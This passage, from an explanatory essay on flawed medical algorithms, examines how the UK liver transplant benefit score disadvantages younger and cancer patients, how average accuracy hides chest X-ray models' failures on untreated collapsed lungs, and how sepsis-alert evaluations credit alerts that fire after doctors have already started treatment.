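| Gain over 20 years | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 29 | 11 |

Over a lifetime, N would gain 18 more years than P. But under the five-year score, P has 1,131 days and N has 463, so P gets the liver.

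Even if a better transplant operation made N certain to survive the full five years afterwards, N's score would rise only to 1.6 years, because N already expects to live 3.4 of those years without a transplant. A patient who was certain to live exactly five years untreated could never score above zero. To overtake P, N would have to deteriorate until the forecast without a transplant was about 20 months.

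A ten-year horizon would still rank P first. In this example, N moves ahead only when the horizon reaches about 18 years, so a modest extension based on better records might not change the order.

### What the score does to real patients

A patient group warned about this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, quotes the group's submission, which said that a five-year limit would understate how many years of life younger patients stood to gain. The group also pointed out that a young adult can lose a career or the chance to start a family because of a long wait.

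Antony Attia and colleagues measured the effect in a modelling study published in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* in 2024. *NLOS Review* (2025) cites the study and comes from PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease that scars the bile ducts. The researchers used the ages and blood test results of patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, filled in other details with representative synthetic data, and calculated the patients' scores. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the UK list.

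Patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 were about equally ill by the usual measures. Both groups had a median of 56 on UKELD, the UK's severity score, which doctors calculate from blood tests. But their median forecasts differed widely.

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days of survival without a transplant (M1) | 861 | 263 |
| Days of survival with a transplant (M2) | 1,573 | 1,599 |
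| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

A younger patient with the median untreated forecast of 861 days could score at most 965, well below the older group's median, even if the transplant guaranteed survival for all five years. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, whereas many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very severe disease. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which the researchers used for comparison, did not rank patients by age.

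These are modelled scores for patients from one unit, not records of who received a liver. Waiting times give some idea of the consequences. According to NHS figures reported by the BBC and summarised by TechInformed, younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. The score may not explain all of that difference, because the two groups also have different diseases.

In November 2023 the *Financial Times* published an investigation that followed Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. As Narayanan and colleagues recount, she discovered by accident that the score existed and found that her liver doctors knew little about it. The NHS repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand the explanation. She eventually found a web app built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team that calculates the score, and saw how strongly the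 score depended on age. Her doctors could not override it, and she had no way to appeal.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in the previous three financial years, and that another 285 had received liver-only transplants by other routes.

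The reply disproves Trivedi's claim as he worded it, but it doesn't show that younger patients had a fair chance. That would require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were. The score accounted for only 133 of the 418 transplants in this age group, or about 32%, which suggests that younger patients depended heavily on the parts of the system where doctors could still choose.

Narayanan and colleagues argue that the problem came mainly from the quantity the score predicted, as with medical spending, rather than from its inputs, which were the focus of public information about the score. They suggest three remedies: collect better data, require the recipients' ages to match a distribution that society considers fair, or stop using age. They dislike the third because removing a sensitive input usually fails, as leaving out race did in the spending algorithm.

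### Patients with liver cancer

The score also disadvantaged many people with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common type of liver cancer. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), a letter to *The Lancet*, pointed out that the model predicted longer survival on the waiting list for patients with cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it. Cancer therefore lowered a patient's estimated need, and the score rarely allocated livers to people with cancer in the scheme's first three years, excluding the Covid suspension.

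The five-year limit can't explain a forecast that adding cancer prolongs life. The more likely cause is that the developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. A May 2020 committee paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme*, shows that the cancer model used 660 registrations and the other used 3,859. If the patients in the cancer records were healthier in other respects, each model could fit its own group reasonably well while the comparison between the groups was badly wrong. An engineer who checked each model separately might never notice the error. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes a single benefit model for both groups, which would put them on the same scale.

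A reader's comment beneath Narayanan and colleagues' essay cites a medical defence of giving cancer patients lower priority. In a reply in *The Lancet*, Raj and colleagues said that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could be a reason to wait before operating, but it doesn't justify predicting that cancer itself helps someone survive.

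NHS Blood and Transplant was already reviewing cancer patients' access to livers by late 2019. Its statisticians tried refitting the models to registrations from 2010 to 2016. A working group agreed that the new scores matched clinical opinion for cancer patients but not for other patients. The statisticians thought this might be because fewer patients were now dying on the list. Successful treatment had perhaps made waiting look safer, much as stopping payment made recovery look quicker in the nursing-home example.

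The organisation introduced new estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it removed the effect of being in hospital from the models for patients without cancer. In April 2025 PSC Support and six other patient organisations asked whether the correction for cancer patients had worked.

### The case for a short horizon

The developers had little choice but to use a short period when they built the models in 2014. Narayanan and colleagues quote the developers' explanation that five-year data "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not. The models used registrations from 2006 to 2012, so someone who joined the list in 2012 had been on it for only about two years by then. A forecast of N's survival over thirty years would have been largely a guess.

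That excuse has weakened with time, because by 2026 patients who had transplants in 2006 could have twenty years of follow-up. A forecast based on their outcomes would still be uncertain, since they were treated with older surgery and drugs. But the five-year score gives the later years a value of zero, which is almost certainly too low for a 30-year-old.

A better reason for putting P first is that P is less likely to survive a wait. Suppose another suitable liver arrives in a year. If P gets the first one, N has about an 85% chance of surviving to receive the second, and the two patients can expect to gain 35.5 years between them. If N goes first, P has a 37% chance of surviving the year, and the expected total is about 33. Treating P first therefore saves more expected years, even when they are counted over the patients' whole lifetimes.

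This remains true in the example as long as N would wait less than about two and a half years for the second liver. But the score does not guarantee that N will get it. If another patient like P joins the list next year, N will be passed over again. A series of decisions that each look sensible can keep N waiting until the advantage of treating P first has gone.

The ethical objection to counting whole lifetimes is that it would almost automatically put older people behind younger ones. P stands to lose nearly all of the life P has left, and it isn't obvious that another patient's chance of reaching 60 should count for more. The patient group took the opposing view in 2015, arguing that younger people have not yet had a chance to live their lives. Choosing between these views requires a judgement about fairness as well as a forecast, and researchers have asked the public to make similar judgements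 about heart transplants.

Trivedi told the *Financial Times* that patients found the age gap particularly unfair because younger people were often born with liver disease, whereas older people more often developed it through drinking and other choices. This argument is about responsibility, but age is a poor guide to that, since an older patient may have an inherited disease and a younger one may drink.

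Defenders of the score can also point to its effect on deaths. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, simulated who would have received livers if the UK had ranked patients by M1 alone, by M2 alone or by the difference between them. They used patients whose records had not been used to build the models. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and produced the most years of life. Attia and colleagues, in their study of age, also acknowledge that short-term deaths fell after the scheme began and that death rates became similar across age groups. Older patients had presumably been at a disadvantage before.

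The monitoring figures are less impressive. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Among adults who joined in each year since then, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly. The figures don't show a lasting reduction in deaths, though they don't prove that the score failed, because the pandemic disrupted some of those years. The UK also began sharing livers nationally when it introduced the score, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this accounts for some of the benefit.

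### A proposed return to need

NHS Blood and Transplant asked patients for their views for a review of the scheme's first five years. In their joint response of April 2025, PSC Support and the other organisations asked the agency to give more weight to years gained beyond the fifth, publish the calculation for peer review and take quality of life into account. One patient, who received a liver at 39, had waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second year. Another, who was 27 at transplant, had secretly planned suicide in case life on the list got worse. Neither kind of suffering affects a score based only on survival unless it changes the forecast of when the patient will die.

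PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, describes the review's draft recommendations. The main one would rank patients by need, using additional clinical factors and quality of life as well as UKELD. Age would no longer enter the calculation as an "unadjusted variable". The other recommendations include an immediate appeals process, a tool that lets people calculate their own priority, and extra points for patients disadvantaged by the basic score.

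PSC Support welcomed most of this but wanted hospitals to keep choosing recipients for livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, at least until the new system had proved fair. It described those livers as a lifeline for some people with PSC, who are typically diagnosed in their twenties or thirties. It had reason to worry about delay, because the draft said NHS Blood and Transplant had failed for more than five years to implement some changes it had already agreed. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still used the Transplant Benefit Score, with age among its inputs.

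Ranking by need would be simpler and would probably help many younger patients, since UKELD was about the same in both age groups. It would not help N against P, because P is much closer to death. It would also stop counting how long people live after a transplant, so the decades N could gain would still not count. The review's proposal would therefore correct the ranking of equally ill patients of different ages without extending the five-year horizon. Extra points or a measure of quality of life could make up for some of this, depending on their weight.

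### Horizon, model and scarcity

Nearly all of the age gap in the Edinburgh study comes from M1, the forecast without a transplant. The younger group's median M1 forecast is 598 days longer than the older group's, while the forecasts after a transplant differ by only 26 days. This fits NHS Blood and Transplant's 2020 analysis, in which a patient's age was a statistically significant predictor of survival on the waiting list but not of survival after a transplant.

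If the model had predicted the same untreated survival for both groups, their scores would have been almost equal despite the five-year limit. The limit therefore doesn't put older patients ahead by itself, but it stops any benefit after year five from offsetting the difference in M1. The 611-day gap between the median scores would close if younger patients gained about 20 months more than older ones after year five. Correcting either the horizon or the model might be enough to remove the older group's advantage, so it would be misleading to attribute a percentage of that advantage to each.

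Some of the difference in untreated survival must be real, because older people are generally frailer. But a ratio of more than three to one between groups with the same severity scores seems too large. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, which uses longer follow-up of American patients, gives an untreated life expectancy of 5.81 years at ages 30 to 49 and 4.81 years at ages 50 to 69. This is only a rough comparison, because the populations and age bands differ. Attia and colleagues also warn that waiting-list data may be biased. For instance, if hospitals quickly gave livers to the sickest young patients, the records would contain few young people who died without one, and the model would overestimate how long young patients survive without a transplant.

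The American study also gives a reason not to expect too much from a longer horizon. A transplant added an average of 4.93 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.43 at ages 30 to 49, 6.30 at ages 50 to 69 and 3.67 from age 70. These averages count years only up to a fixed point, so they probably miss many of the years that the youngest patients gain. Even so, they suggest that a somewhat longer horizon would bring the age groups closer together without giving the young automatic priority.

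Scarcity explains why someone has to go without a liver, but not why it should be N. With two livers, both N and P would receive one, however the score ranked them. NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* describes draft guidance recommending a technique that lets surgeons assess how well a liver works before they remove it from the donor. If more usable livers cut N's wait from three years to one, N's chance of surviving to the transplant would rise from 61% to 85%, even if the score still ranked P first.

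## Average accuracy in chest X-ray reading

A correct X-ray reading for one patient takes nothing from another, unlike the liver that Patients N and P competed for. A program that reads X-rays can still serve some patients badly, because engineers usually train it to minimise its average error and then judge it by an average too.

### How an average weights patients

A program's total error rate is the sum, over all groups of patients, of each group's share multiplied by its error rate:

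total error = share₁ × error₁ + share₂ × error₂ + …

Suppose a group makes up 0.5% of patients and a change to the program raises its error rate from 10% to 50%. This adds only 0.005 × 40 = 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate. If the change also lowers everyone else's error rate by 0.3 points, the overall rate falls by about 0.1 points, and the engineer keeps the change. Among 100,000 patients, 200 more people in the small group get a wrong reading and about 300 fewer people outside it do. The change would be an improvement if all errors did equal harm, but it does far more harm than good if the 200 have a condition that can kill within hours and the 300 have harmless scars.

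Training, like average accuracy, weights each group by its share of the images. For each image, the training procedure calculates how to change the model's adjustable numbers to reduce the error on that image. It then applies the average of these changes, so a group with 0.5% of the images supplies 0.5% of the changes being averaged.

A hypothetical model has a single dial. The right setting is 0 for common images and 10 for rare ones, which make up 0.5% of the total. If the error on an image is the square of the dial's distance from the right setting, the average error is lowest at 0.995 × 0 + 0.005 × 10 = 0.05. That setting is almost perfect for the common images but hardly better for the rare ones than if the engineer had left them out of the training data.

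If the model has a second parameter that affects only the rare images, it can set one parameter to 0 and the other to 10, and the average error falls to zero. Minimising an average therefore doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy on a small group, but it does when the model can't distinguish the group, has too few examples of it, or can rely on an easier clue that works for most other patients. The same weighting matters when a company trains a language model on the average of many people's preferences.

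### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, while the edge of the collapsed lung may be only a faint line.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network tested on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then labelled which test images showed a drain. The network's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without one.

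About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set were already being treated with a drain. These patients were usually in little danger, whereas an untreated collapse can be fatal. The network did worst on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. The researchers call this problem hidden stratification, meaning that a single label covers groups of cases that differ in important ways and that nobody has recorded separately.

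If both groups are compared with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC is the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by group size. With drains in 80% of cases, it would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, which is higher than the reported 0.87. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, used newer labels that show drains in 1,692 of 2,665 collapsed-lung test images, or 63%. That share would give an overall AUC of 0.88. The two studies may not have used the same test images, so the true share is uncertain, but most cases in both studies had drains.

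Rarity alone can't explain the failure, since at least a fifth of the collapsed lungs had no drain. The label also contributed, because it recorded whether a lung had collapsed but not whether anyone had treated it, so a model could predict the label well by finding drains. Sepsis alerts that fire after doctors have acted have a similar fault.

Other studies support this explanation. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model, performed poorly on collapsed lungs without drains and improved as the share of cases with drains rose. In *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray*, researchers excluded images with drains and marked the location of each collapse, and their models reached an AUC above 0.94. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.77 because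 the images were different, but it shows that a model can detect collapsed lungs without relying on drains.

Reviewing errors, as the radiologist did, works only if the reviewer spots the pattern. Doctors can instead decide in advance which subgroups to label. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip-fracture model that found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, but they accounted for about 4 of the 12 that the model missed.

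Another method automatically sorts images into clusters according to the model's internal representation of them. For collapsed lungs, it produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of the images showed chest drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. The method needed no drain labels, but it failed to separate the important subgroups in a set of limb X-rays.

### Drains and missed diagnoses in newer models

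Engineers now often start from a foundation model, already trained on a large collection of images, and adapt it to a particular task. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested how well eight of these models detect small lung collapses. When they trained only a simple final layer, the models found between 84% and 97% of the cases with a chest tube and between 44% and 58% of those without one. Ark+, which had the best overall AUC at 0.964, found only 48% of the small collapses without a tube.

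Retraining the whole model raised this share to 72% for MedImageInsight and 59% for Ark+, but did not significantly raise it for the other six. Li and colleagues compare the weaker results to random guessing. That may be too harsh, because finding half of the cases is no better than chance only if the model also flags about half of the comparable healthy patients. The samples were also small, with about 28 such cases in each test run.

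In this study, 138 of the 4,758 images (2.9%) showed a small collapse without a tube. A model that missed half of them would lose only 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy.

*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained on X-rays paired with written reports. Five performed better on images with chest drains than on images without them. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, was no better than guessing at detecting collapsed lungs in a separate test, so its performance had little room to fall on images without drains.

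Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they trained a final layer on one of these models, MedCLIP. Its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But they appear to have compared images of collapsed lungs with drains to other images with drains, so the model could not use the presence of a drain to identify a collapsed lung. Their drain labels were also unreliable for patients without a collapsed lung. When they checked five of these images, they found drains in three that were labelled as having none.

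A model can also rank patients equally well in every group but miss more cases in one group because of the cut-off. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) divides patients into quarters by how likely they were, before the X-ray, to have a condition. For collapsed lungs, the AUC was 0.86 in the least likely quarter and 0.84 in the most likely quarter. With a single cut-off, the model found 27% of the cases in the least likely quarter and 60% in the most likely. When each quarter had its own cut-off, set to clear 95% of its patients without a collapsed lung, the model found 43% and 45%. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a single cut-off can cause a model to miss the cases that doctors least expect.

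In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) found a more extreme failure in models that answer written questions about images. They asked five models about seven findings, with 432 positive and 432 negative X-rays for each finding. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL detected none of the 432 collapsed lungs. The two models still gave fluent explanations, sometimes describing the signs of a collapsed lung and then denying they were present.

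The paper's title slightly overstates how much the average obscured for these two models, since their overall accuracy was only 53% and 52% on a test where guessing gives 50%. MedGemma is a better example. It had the highest average accuracy, at 70%, but found only 38% of the collapsed lungs, while Lingshu averaged 62% and found 67% of them. On a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each collapse, Lingshu also balanced missed cases against false alarms better. A hospital that chose by average accuracy would have bought MedGemma, the worse of the two for this condition.

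A larger model did not necessarily solve the problem. A version of Qwen2.5-VL about ten times the size found only 4% of the collapsed lungs, although the larger MedGemma found 57%, compared with 38% for the smaller one. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from changing the adapter, the small component that fits a foundation model to a task. Some gaps between subgroups narrowed and others widened.

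### The average patient fallacy

Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025), in *The Average Patient Fallacy*, argue that training for average performance fails rare patients by design. They describe a 23-year-old woman whose lungs failed after she took the antibiotic Bactrim for acne. Her hospital's AI warning system never issued an alert. It had learned mainly from patients whose lungs failed because of sepsis, pneumonia or injury, and her case did not follow their pattern.

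In their formal argument, they divide patients into a common group and a rare group, which makes up a share π of all patients. They state that the rare group's total pull on the model during training is at most π/(1 − π) times the common group's, or 1/199 for a group of 0.5%. They conclude that the trained model equals the best model for common patients plus a small correction, which shrinks to zero as π does. In the example with one dial, the correction is 0.05.

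The limit on the pull cannot hold throughout training. The ratio is 1/199 when the dial is at 5, where common and rare images are equally far from their right settings. As the dial nears 0.05, each common image pulls less and each rare one pulls more, until the two total pulls are equal and opposite and the dial stops. The conclusion is still right for a model with one dial, but a model with a second dial can serve both groups, however rare one of them is. The argument therefore identifies a risk of average-based training but does not prove that every model will fail rare patients.

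Azhir and colleagues report no experiment, so their examples from cancer, heart disease and eye disease illustrate their argument but do not test it. They note that about 70% of lung cancers with a particular mutation respond to certain drugs, compared with 10% in unselected patients. This shows that a small group can matter a great deal, but not that a model overlooked it. The drain studies provide stronger evidence of harm to an important subgroup, though the harm probably had more to do with an easy visual clue than with the subgroup's rarity.

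Azhir and colleagues' proposals are useful even if the theory is too strong. A hospital could report the difference in performance between common and rare cases, which would be 0.94 − 0.77 = 0.17 for lungs with and without drains. It could also report how far the model's confidence differs from its accuracy on rare cases. Making the model worse on common cases would also close the performance gap, so Azhir and colleagues suggest requiring performance on those cases to stay above a fixed baseline.

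One proposal for choosing which cases to monitor is a Rarity Index, equal to 1/prevalence multiplied by a score for clinical importance, with 100 as a possible threshold. This seems to give rarity too much weight. If the importance score ran from 0 to 1, a trivial condition scoring 0.001 would have an index of 1,000 if it affected one person in a million, while a deadly condition affecting one in fifty would have an index of at most 50.

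They also want developers to weight each training case by factors such as the risk of death, the potential for scientific discovery and fairness to neglected groups. They want doctors, patients, economists and ethicists to agree on the weights and publish their reasons. They accept that ordinary averages may be suitable for routine screening, where resources are limited.

### Training for rare or badly served groups

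The simplest way to change the training objective is reweighting, which multiplies the error on certain images by a chosen number. In the one-dial example, giving each rare image a weight of 20 moves the dial only from 0.05 to about 0.9. A weight of 199 gives the two groups equal influence and moves the dial to 5, where both groups have the same large error. The unweighted average error rises from about 0.5 to 25. This increase should be smaller for a model that can treat the groups differently, but a large weight on a few images may lead the model to memorise them instead of learning what they have in common.

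Focal loss gives extra weight to images that the model finds difficult, so nobody has to name the groups. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, its usual form is

loss = −α(1 − p)^γ log p

where α is an optional weight and γ controls how strongly training concentrates on hard cases. Under the ordinary loss, −log p, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 22 times as much as one with p = 0.9. With γ = 2 and equal α, it counts about 1,770 times as much. This might help with untreated collapsed lungs that the model has missed. But an image can also be difficult because its label is wrong, and focal loss then trains the model hardest on the mistake. Azhir and colleagues add that the bias towards common cases persists when a condition affects far fewer than 1% of patients.

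Worst-group training, often called group DRO, minimises the average error of whichever group currently has the highest error. It can perform much worse on common cases in order to help one small group. It also needs a group label for every training image, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that medical datasets often lack the information needed to define the groups. Some newer methods need fewer labels, for example by looking for difficult images instead.

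Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, compared several of these approaches on two chest X-ray collections, VinDr-CXR and MIMIC-CXR. The asymmetric loss in the table is another loss function developers use when positive cases are rare.

| Method | Rare findings missed, VinDr-CXR | Rare findings missed, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% | 85.9% |
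| Asymmetric loss | 55.1% | 86.4% |
| Asymmetric loss, more weight on rare findings | 61.4% | 85.1% |
| Worst-group training | 54.0% | 88.8% |
| Asymmetric loss, more weight on rare findings in small subgroups | 47.1% | 86.6% |
| The same subgroup-weighted model with new cut-offs for rare findings | 26.9% | 74.1% |

On MIMIC-CXR, the larger collection, none of the training methods made much difference. *Stride-Net* (2026) similarly notes that attempts to make chest X-ray models fairer have often brought inconsistent or fragile gains. Changing the cut-offs helped on both collections without changing the model's scores.

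The new cut-offs also produced many more alerts. On VinDr-CXR, the model's reports of rare findings rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 X-rays, which is about 510 extra reports across the 1,500 test images. Those images contained only 56 rare findings, so at least 450 of the extra reports were false. A stricter setting produced 18.2 reports per 100 X-rays and missed 31.3% of the rare findings, which may be a better compromise for a busy hospital. All the VinDr-CXR percentages are uncertain because there were so few positive cases.

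### Withholding uncertain answers

Selective prediction means letting a model answer only when its confidence is high. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) explains that developers can set a minimum coverage so that the model does not become accurate by refusing nearly everything.

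Raising the required confidence usually lowers coverage and improves average accuracy. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) shows that raising it can also make the answers less accurate for the group the model already serves worst.

One of the study's five datasets contained chest X-rays of patients with and without pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The researchers selected the training images so that 90% showed either both an effusion and a support device, such as a chest drain, or neither. Patients with an effusion but no device made up 5,467 of the 112,100 training images and tended to be the worst-served group. As coverage (the share of cases the model answers) fell, average accuracy rose, but accuracy in this group improved little at first and then declined.

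Jones and colleagues explain such results with the margin, which is the model's confidence in its answer, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. They prove that if a group's margins follow a symmetric distribution of a broad type that includes the bell curve, the direction of the effect depends on the group's accuracy before any answers are withheld. If that accuracy is at least 50%, withholding more answers never lowers the group's accuracy. If it is below 50%, withholding more never raises the group's accuracy and generally lowers it.

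The invented figures below show how this works. In both groups, the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1 in the well-served group and −0.5 in the badly served group, which makes up 5% of patients. The model answers only when its confidence is at least 1.

| | Accuracy when the model answers everyone | Coverage after withholding | Accuracy of the remaining answers |
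|---|---|---|---|
| Well-served group | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Badly served group | 31% | 38% | 18% |
| All patients | 81% | 52% | 93% |

Most of the model's answers about the badly served group are wrong, many of them confidently so, and removing the doubtful answers therefore leaves a higher share of errors. A group that started at 60% accuracy would instead improve to about 68%, but it would still fall further behind the well-served group.

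The theorem doesn't directly cover the effusion data. The worst group's accuracy began above 50%, but its margins had a long tail of confident errors, so their distribution was not symmetric. A hospital therefore can't assume that withholding is safe for every group with accuracy above 50%. Worst-group training reduced the problem in the experiments, though a small gap remained on the chest X-rays.

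Withholding answers can help a group, even when the accuracy of the model's remaining answers falls, if a doctor reads the withheld cases. In the invented example, the model answers 38 of every 100 badly served patients and gets 7 right. If a doctor reads the other 62 and is right 90% of the time, about 63 of the 100 patients get a correct reading, compared with 31 when the model answers everyone. If no doctor is free to read the withheld images, only 7 patients get a correct reading. Jones and colleagues leave to later work the drawbacks of withholding and whether it is fair for coverage to differ between groups.

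How much a doctor can help also depends on how the hospital refers cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) calls deferral to humans "far from a neutral fix", because a model's uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups. Those patients may wait longer if the doctors have a backlog. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) tests a system that sends skin images either to clinicians or to models specialised in particular subgroups. At 50% coverage, the system sent about 15% of the images to the wrong specialised model and 35% to the right one, although each model also worked adequately on the other subgroup.

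Referral can't help when the model is confidently wrong. In the invented example, 31 of every 100 badly served patients still get a wrong answer that no doctor checks. This can happen with real X-rays too. In Kale and Bajwa's test, Qwen2.5-VL's average confidence on the collapsed-lung questions was 97.6%, but it was right only half the time. A rule that referred uncertain cases would probably have sent very few of its missed collapses to a doctor.

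Doctors could also look for such errors by reading a random sample of the X-rays that the model labels clear with high confidence. If the model had missed a collapsed lung in 0.5% of these X-rays, doctors would need to read about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one missed case.

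## Sepsis alerts judged on patients already under treatment

A sepsis alert system scores the same hospital patient every few minutes, so anyone evaluating the system has to decide which scores to count. A high score may be of little use if the doctor has already started treatment.

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022) reports more than 1.7 million cases a year in the United States, with at least 350,000 adults dying in hospital or leaving for hospice care. Antibiotics and fluids work best when given early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. If that increase is relative, a six-hour delay would raise a 15% risk of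 death to about 19%.

Doctors miss cases of sepsis because the early symptoms are vague. According to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), it can be hard to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care. An early-warning score is meant to find the patients whom clinicians have not yet recognised, and these are the patients who are missed if it fails.

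### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, whose electronic records cover about half of American patients, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model gives each item in a patient's record a fixed weight and combines the weighted items into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital sets its own cut-off for an alert, and Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8.

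The model's label came from billing codes. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who called them imprecise. A bill for treating sepsis shows that a doctor recognised it, but not when the patient became ill. The label therefore partly measured what the health system had done, as medical spending does.

The inputs also included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the order helps the model predict sepsis but gives the doctor no new information. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the inputs.

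### One patient's afternoon

Patient Q, an invented example, is in a hospital that sends an alert when the score reaches 6. The doctor first orders a lactate test, which can show that tissues are short of oxygen, and a blood culture to check for bacteria.

| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Q arrives with a cough | 2 |
| 13:00 | Q's pulse rises and Q seems confused | 4 |
| 14:00 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test and a blood culture | 4 |
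| 14:20 | The doctor orders antibiotics | 5 |
| 15:00 | The score takes the orders into account and the alert fires | 13 |
| 16:00 | Tests show kidney damage, and Q meets the formal criteria for sepsis | 20 |

A common way to evaluate the model is to take the highest score before the patient meets the criteria. For Q this is 13, so the alert counts as correct, with an hour's warning. But the doctor had suspected sepsis an hour before the alert. If the evaluation counts only scores from before the first order, Q's highest score is 4 and the model counts as having missed the case.

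Suppose Patient R has the same illness, but the doctor on duty is busy and orders nothing. R's score stays at 4 and no alert fires, although R needs one far more than Q does. The model can therefore do well in an evaluation by flagging patients like Q while missing patients like R, much as the X-ray models did best on collapsed lungs that doctors had already drained.

### Two studies at the University of Michigan

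Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the first version in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Tech Brew (2021) and MedCity News (2021) reported this as the model being right 63% of the time, but AUC doesn't measure how many patients a model classifies correctly.

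At a cut-off of 6, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. It alerted on 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, and only 843 of these, about 12%, involved sepsis.

Most of those 843 patients were already getting prompt treatment. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, which the study defined as those given before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The hospital would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

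Doctors also promptly treated around two-thirds of the patients the model missed, according to Slashdot's *A Hospital Algorithm Designed To Predict a Deadly Condition Misses Most Cases*, which quotes The Verge. Neither the model nor the doctors caught the remaining 600 or so in time, so the model flagged fewer than one in four of the patients who most needed an alert.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then measured how the results changed with different cutoff times for counting scores. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and took each patient's highest score up to the cutoff.

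| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a blood culture was ordered | 0.53 | Not given | 5.9% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

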